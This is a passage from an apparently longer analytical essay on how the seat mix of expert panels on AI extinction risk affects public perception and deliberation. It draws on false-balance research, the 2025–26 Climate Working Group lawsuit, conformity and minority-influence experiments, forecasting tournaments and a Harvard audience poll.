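The error may also tend toward reassurance. In Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change*, Rapp says that people who hear both sides tend to prefer the more comforting one, reasoning that they needn't worry if somebody says there is nothing to worry about. If audiences treat AI the same way, a balanced panel could reassure people even where pessimists hold more seats than their share of the field. But the reassuring view was always in the minority in the climate change experiments, so they can't show what happens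 when the alarming view is in the minority.

They also tested members of the public who spent a few minutes on a short text or video. An official who receives a panel's report can question the panel's members and ask staff to check the annexes, which should reduce the problem unless the official reads only the summary.

### A panel drawn from one side

In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, convened a Climate Working Group of five scientists. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) describes them as having contradicted established research. Their report questioned how severe global warming is, and the administration used it in its effort to repeal the endangerment finding, the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten public health. US climate rules are based on that finding. The group went further than false balance, because a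 minority view held every seat instead of half.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued in August 2025 under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The act requires government advisory committees to contain balanced viewpoints and meet in public, according to S&P Global's *Environmental groups challenge climate study used to justify endangerment finding repeal* (2025). The department argued that the act didn't apply because the group had only exchanged facts with an official. Judge William Young rejected that argument in September, and the government later stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the law, according to E&E News. Records released on the judge's orders indicate that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, according to TribLive's *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules*.

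On 30 January 2026 Young declared that the act had applied to the group. The reporter Lisa Friedman writes that Young said the department did not deny failing to assemble a balance of viewpoints. According to the Climate Litigation Database, he was satisfied that the government had made up for its secrecy by disclosing the records, and he dismissed the Environmental Protection Agency from the case. In a brief filed that month, the Environmental Defense Fund (2026) and its co-plaintiff had sought more, arguing that the court had to set aside the department's unlawful actions. The department had already disbanded the group soon after the lawsuit began.

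Since the department had stopped contesting the violations, the court did not need to decide what would have made the climate panel balanced. Adding five mainstream scientists would have left the dissenters with half the seats, which critics of false balance would also dislike. Allocating seats in proportion to views in the field might have left the dissenters with none. An American agency that appointed an AI risk panel under the same law could face the same question, and it could not use this case to determine how many optimists to appoint.

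### What an organiser can publish

Publishing the selection rule takes little effort and lets journalists and specialists spot a lopsided panel. The report on the eight-week study includes its rule. But ordinary readers may not make much use of this information. Koehler told his participants that he had taken one comment from each side, and the comments still affected them. Readers may also judge panel members by their opinions. *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople's judgments of expertise*, a study of how Americans assess experts on abortion, reports that sharing the reader's view raised an expert's credibility more than twice as much as having a relevant academic background.

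An organiser can also state each camp's share of the field, preferably in a sentence at the front of the report, such as "Pessimists hold half the seats on this panel but made up a tenth of the experts in the latest survey." The climate experiments suggest that this would help, but only if the figure is sound, because an exaggerated majority would mislead readers as badly as a false tie. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* reports that an early survey in Argentina found only 78% agreement among scientists that a virus causes COVID-19. A later survey with different wording found over 99%. If wording can matter this much on a settled question, an organiser should print the exact question, cut-off and population behind any figure for AI pessimists.

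The statement may also need repeating. *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage* (2022) reports a four-round experiment on Americans, 2,898 of whom took part in the last round. Accurate beliefs gained from science reporting weakened with time and with exposure to sceptical opinion. A minister who reads the panel's preface in January may have forgotten it by a vote in June.

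Reporting results by camp stops a pooled figure from hiding the disagreement, but it can also create false balance. A table with one row for "20%" and another for "0.12%" makes the camps look evenly matched, even if a footnote gives the number of experts in each. A chart with one dot for each expert in a survey of the field would avoid this, and the organiser could mark where the panel's members fall on it.

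Before they publish, organisers can check whether any of this works by giving a draft summary to a few dozen readers and asking a version of Koehler's question: of 20 more experts in the field, how many would put the risk above 10%? If the survey implies two but the readers say ten, the summary needs rewriting.

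## How the mix of members changes the discussion

The pooling calculations have assumed that members' estimates don't depend on who else is on the panel. That is reasonable for a questionnaire, but members who talk before answering may react to each other and to how many people are on each side. A plain average depends mostly on the pessimists' figures, so an organiser who uses one has most reason to worry about pressure on the pessimists. On the earlier panel of 18 optimists and two pessimists, the average would fall from 2.1% to 1.1% if discussion led both pessimists to halve their estimates.

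### A lone dissenter and one ally

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes the best-known experiments on disagreeing with everyone else in the room. Asch asked groups of seven to nine male students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth. All but one of the students in each group were working for him, and those students gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. People judging such lines alone are wrong less than 1% of the time. The 123 real subjects gave the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time, although about a quarter never did.

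In Asch's experiments, a single opponent had almost no effect on the subject (3.6% errors), two had some (13.6%) and three had nearly the full effect (31.8%). When one other person answered correctly, subjects made only a quarter as many errors. Other accounts give different figures for this drop. *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities* (Latane and Wolf, 1981) reports a fall from 33% to 13%, while *Conformity* (Adetula, Adetula and colleagues) reports one from 32% to 5%.

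Even an ally who chose the wrong line helped subjects resist the majority. When the ally chose a line even further from the truth than the majority's, subjects' errors fell to 9%. An ally whose choice lay between the majority's and the truth reduced the majority's effect by about a third. On an AI panel, someone who puts the risk at 5% might make it easier for a pessimist at 20% to disagree with a room of optimists, though nobody has tested this. Asch also had some allies join the majority after six rounds, and the subjects they left then conformed about as often as people who had never had an ally.

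The basic result held up when Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment with 210 people at the University of Bern in *The power of social influence* (2023). The error rate was 33%, or 25% when they paid subjects for correct answers. They also asked five political questions with no correct answer. When the rest of the group said trade unions should have more power, 72% of subjects agreed, compared with 29% when the group said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

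These subjects were students among strangers, and Franzen and Mader suggest that the students may rarely have thought about the political questions. Most people on an AI risk panel have thought about the subject a lot and have a public position to defend, which should make them harder to sway. But their task is also much harder than comparing lines, and Adetula and colleagues conclude that people rely more on the group when a task is difficult or ambiguous. High stakes may not reduce conformity on such tasks. Franzen and Mader describe a small study of eyewitness judgments in which a cash prize halved conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones.

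### When everyone starts on the same side

Asch's subjects faced people who disagreed with them. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day*, studied groups whose members already leaned the same way. They had 63 citizens of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, Colorado, discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, with each group drawn from one city. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative.

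Psychologists call this group polarization. One likely reason is that people in a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for what they already believe. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), the same three researchers report that discussion also made members' views more alike. Even the members' anonymous statements became more extreme, so they were not just trying to impress their neighbours.

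Discussion can have the opposite effect in other settings. In deliberations described by the political scientist James Fishkin, Republicans' support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). But the participants also discussed evidence about the taxes immigrants pay and the crimes they commit, so the mix of people may not fully explain the change. Neither project shows how many opponents a group needs to prevent polarization.

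A small panel drawn at random can easily contain only optimists. If it polarized, its average estimate might fall from 0.12% to 0.06%, which would hardly affect a government's plans. An all-pessimist panel that went from 20% to 40% could affect them a lot. These examples extrapolate from political opinions to probability estimates, and experts who know the opposing arguments well may polarize less than the Colorado citizens did.

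### A small minority that doesn't waver

A minority sometimes wins over members of the majority. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes a 1969 experiment in which the psychologist Serge Moscovici and two colleagues showed blue slides to groups of six. In some groups, two members were working for the experimenters. When these two called every slide green, the other four said "green" 8.42% of the time, compared with 0.25% in groups without them. When the two were inconsistent and called only two thirds of the slides green, the figure was 1.25%.

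A consistent minority has a real but small effect on the rest of a group. In a 1976 version of the experiment, a consistent minority of two led the others to call blue slides "green" about 10% of the time, while a consistent majority of four led them to do so 40% of the time.

Moscovici believed that minorities change what people privately think, while majorities mostly change what they say aloud. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tested this with the after-image, the colour people see on a white screen once a slide disappears. A confederate called blue slides green. The experimenters told some of the 46 subjects that few earlier participants had agreed with her, and told others that most had. Only the subjects who thought she was in the minority reported after-images that shifted towards the one a green slide would leave.

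Replications have undermined that result. Butera and colleagues describe a replication in which majorities had the same effect, and later work that suggests a strange answer makes people look harder at the slide. In a review of 97 experiments that they also describe, minorities had more influence on private and indirect measures than on public ones, as Moscovici claimed, but majorities changed private views too. An organiser should therefore collect final estimates privately, because an optimist who has become more worried may not want to say so in front of other optimists.

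In most of this research the minority has no special standing. Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) note in *Self definition defensive processing and influence* that researchers often define minorities as lacking special competence or status, partly to distinguish them from experts with unusual views. A Turing Award winner who disagrees with the rest of a panel starts with much more authority than a student who calls a blue slide green.

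Butera and colleagues, however, report another experiment in which a minority lost all its influence when subjects learned that a line-judging task involved optical illusions, apparently because people assumed the minority was mistaken. Members of an AI panel may likewise dismiss a minority's view as an error. The minority's manner can also matter. In experiments on political issues such as the environment, minorities who said they were "rather" in favour of some proposals generally won more open agreement than those who were "absolutely" in favour of everything.

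Several studies suggest that a minority has more influence when it has more than one member. Latane and Wolf describe a 1977 experiment that put one, two, three or four confederates with six real subjects. Three confederates had significantly more influence than one or two, while the result for four did not differ significantly from the others. The subjects answered aloud, however, so anyone who adopted the minority's answer also made the minority larger.

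Latane and Wolf offer a formula for the influence of N people:

I = s × N^t

Here s is the influence of one person and t is less than one, so each extra person adds less influence than the one before. In two of their three data sets, t is about a half. They also propose that the pressure on a member equals the influence of the opposing side divided by that of the member's own side. If t is a half and everyone is equally persuasive, the pressure on each pessimist on a panel of 20 is as follows.

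| Pessimists | Optimists | Pressure on each pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | √19 = 4.4 |
| 2 | 18 | √9 = 3.0 |
| 3 | 17 | √5.7 = 2.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

Adding a second pessimist reduces the pressure more than adding any later one. The exact figures are not very reliable, because Butera and colleagues cite later work in which curves of this kind usually fit no better than a straight line.

### Forecasters who hardly moved

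The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offers much closer evidence on AI risk. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which superforecasters and experts worked together in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

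According to *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023), the participants exchanged millions of words and made thousands of forecasts, but their beliefs converged very little. They disagreed most about AI. The organisers found the lack of convergence puzzling because they had given participants good reasons to persuade one another.

If these forecasters had conformed as readily as Asch's students, their estimates should have moved much closer together. Their resistance suggests that experienced people can hear strong disagreement about AI for months without giving in. But each side had dozens of members in the tournament as a whole, so the result doesn't show how a single pessimist would respond to 11 optimists. It also doesn't show whether people held out because they had good reasons or because they were stubborn.

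### An evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 had a larger effect on its audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Greg Kestin and Nate Soares, reports a poll of people who came to hear Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

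About 180 people attended, and 89 answered matching anonymous surveys before and after. They chose among seven ranges for the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming that companies developed AI largely unimpeded. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 became more worried and six less worried.

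| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the arguments before. The groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not just catching up with people who knew more. The newcomers' confidence also rose by 0.8 of a point on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience.

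The expert row represents two people who changed their minds, which is too few to show a trend. The study had no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors. Some people may have felt they should report more worry after a talk about extinction, even in an anonymous poll. The only guest on stage was a pessimist, and a moderator who raises objections is not the same as an optimist who believes them, so the study can't show how the audience would have reacted to a debate between equal camps.

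Still, the pattern fits the tournament, where people who had studied the questions hardly changed their estimates. If the pattern holds, the mix of speakers matters most when some of the people giving estimates are new to the subject. These could include economists, officials or the elicitation specialist on a seismic-style integration team. An organiser could have them read both cases before they hear either camp's best speaker.

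### How many seats a minority needs

The laboratory evidence favours giving any minority at least two seats. The benefit of an ally is well tested for judging lines, but applying it to AI experts is an inference, and the tournament suggests that experts may need less protection than students. Three seats would be safer than two, because if one of two pessimists changes her mind, as she should be free to do, the other is left alone, like Asch's subjects whose ally abandoned them. When pessimists are a small part of the field, a small random panel will often have fewer than two of them.

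None of these studies tested whether equal numbers turn members into advocates. The nearest evidence is a 1985 experiment, described by Butera and colleagues, in which one person discussed abortion with three opponents. As the discussion went on, the lone person's critical thoughts were increasingly about relations with the opponents, while the group of three thought more about what their single opponent was saying. The experiment had no evenly split groups. The eight-week study had equal camps, which showed little sign of the polarization seen in Colorado.

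The Colorado results suggest a different danger in letting each camp prepare by itself. Ten pessimists who spend a day agreeing on their case may become more extreme and more alike, and so may ten optimists. An organiser who wants equal camps can mix them from the first meeting. Asking members to act as evaluators instead of proponents may also discourage advocacy, though the evidence here doesn't show how well that works with evenly split panels.

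### Private estimates and anonymity

Collecting private estimates before the discussion gives the organiser figures that the discussion can't have influenced. If the pooled estimate falls from 2.1% to 1.1% after the discussion, the organiser can publish both figures and ask members who changed their estimates whether an argument persuaded them or they felt outnumbered.

Thinking alone before a discussion doesn't necessarily make people less likely to change their minds. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment on issues such as facial recognition and work requirements for Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Some participants reflected privately with an AI guide before discussing the issue. Their opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points over the whole experiment, compared with 0.76 and 0.79 in the other two conditions,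 but these differences were not statistically significant. Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in each group in every condition, most of all among people who had used the guide.

Anonymity may reduce embarrassment, but people are still influenced by how many others hold a view. Franzen and Mader describe an early experiment with anonymous answers in which 58% of people under group pressure agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of people who answered alone. Strangers can have an effect even after they have left. Latane and Wolf report that researchers asked 1,008 students to sign for or against statements about local newspapers, and a single earlier signature swayed about 20% of those who would otherwise have taken the other side.

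A Delphi survey that shows everyone the group's answers could have a similar effect, although these experiments didn't test Delphi surveys. An organiser could show members the arguments from each camp but hide how many people support them until everyone has submitted a second estimate. The members would lose little useful information, because the organiser chose how many of each camp to invite.
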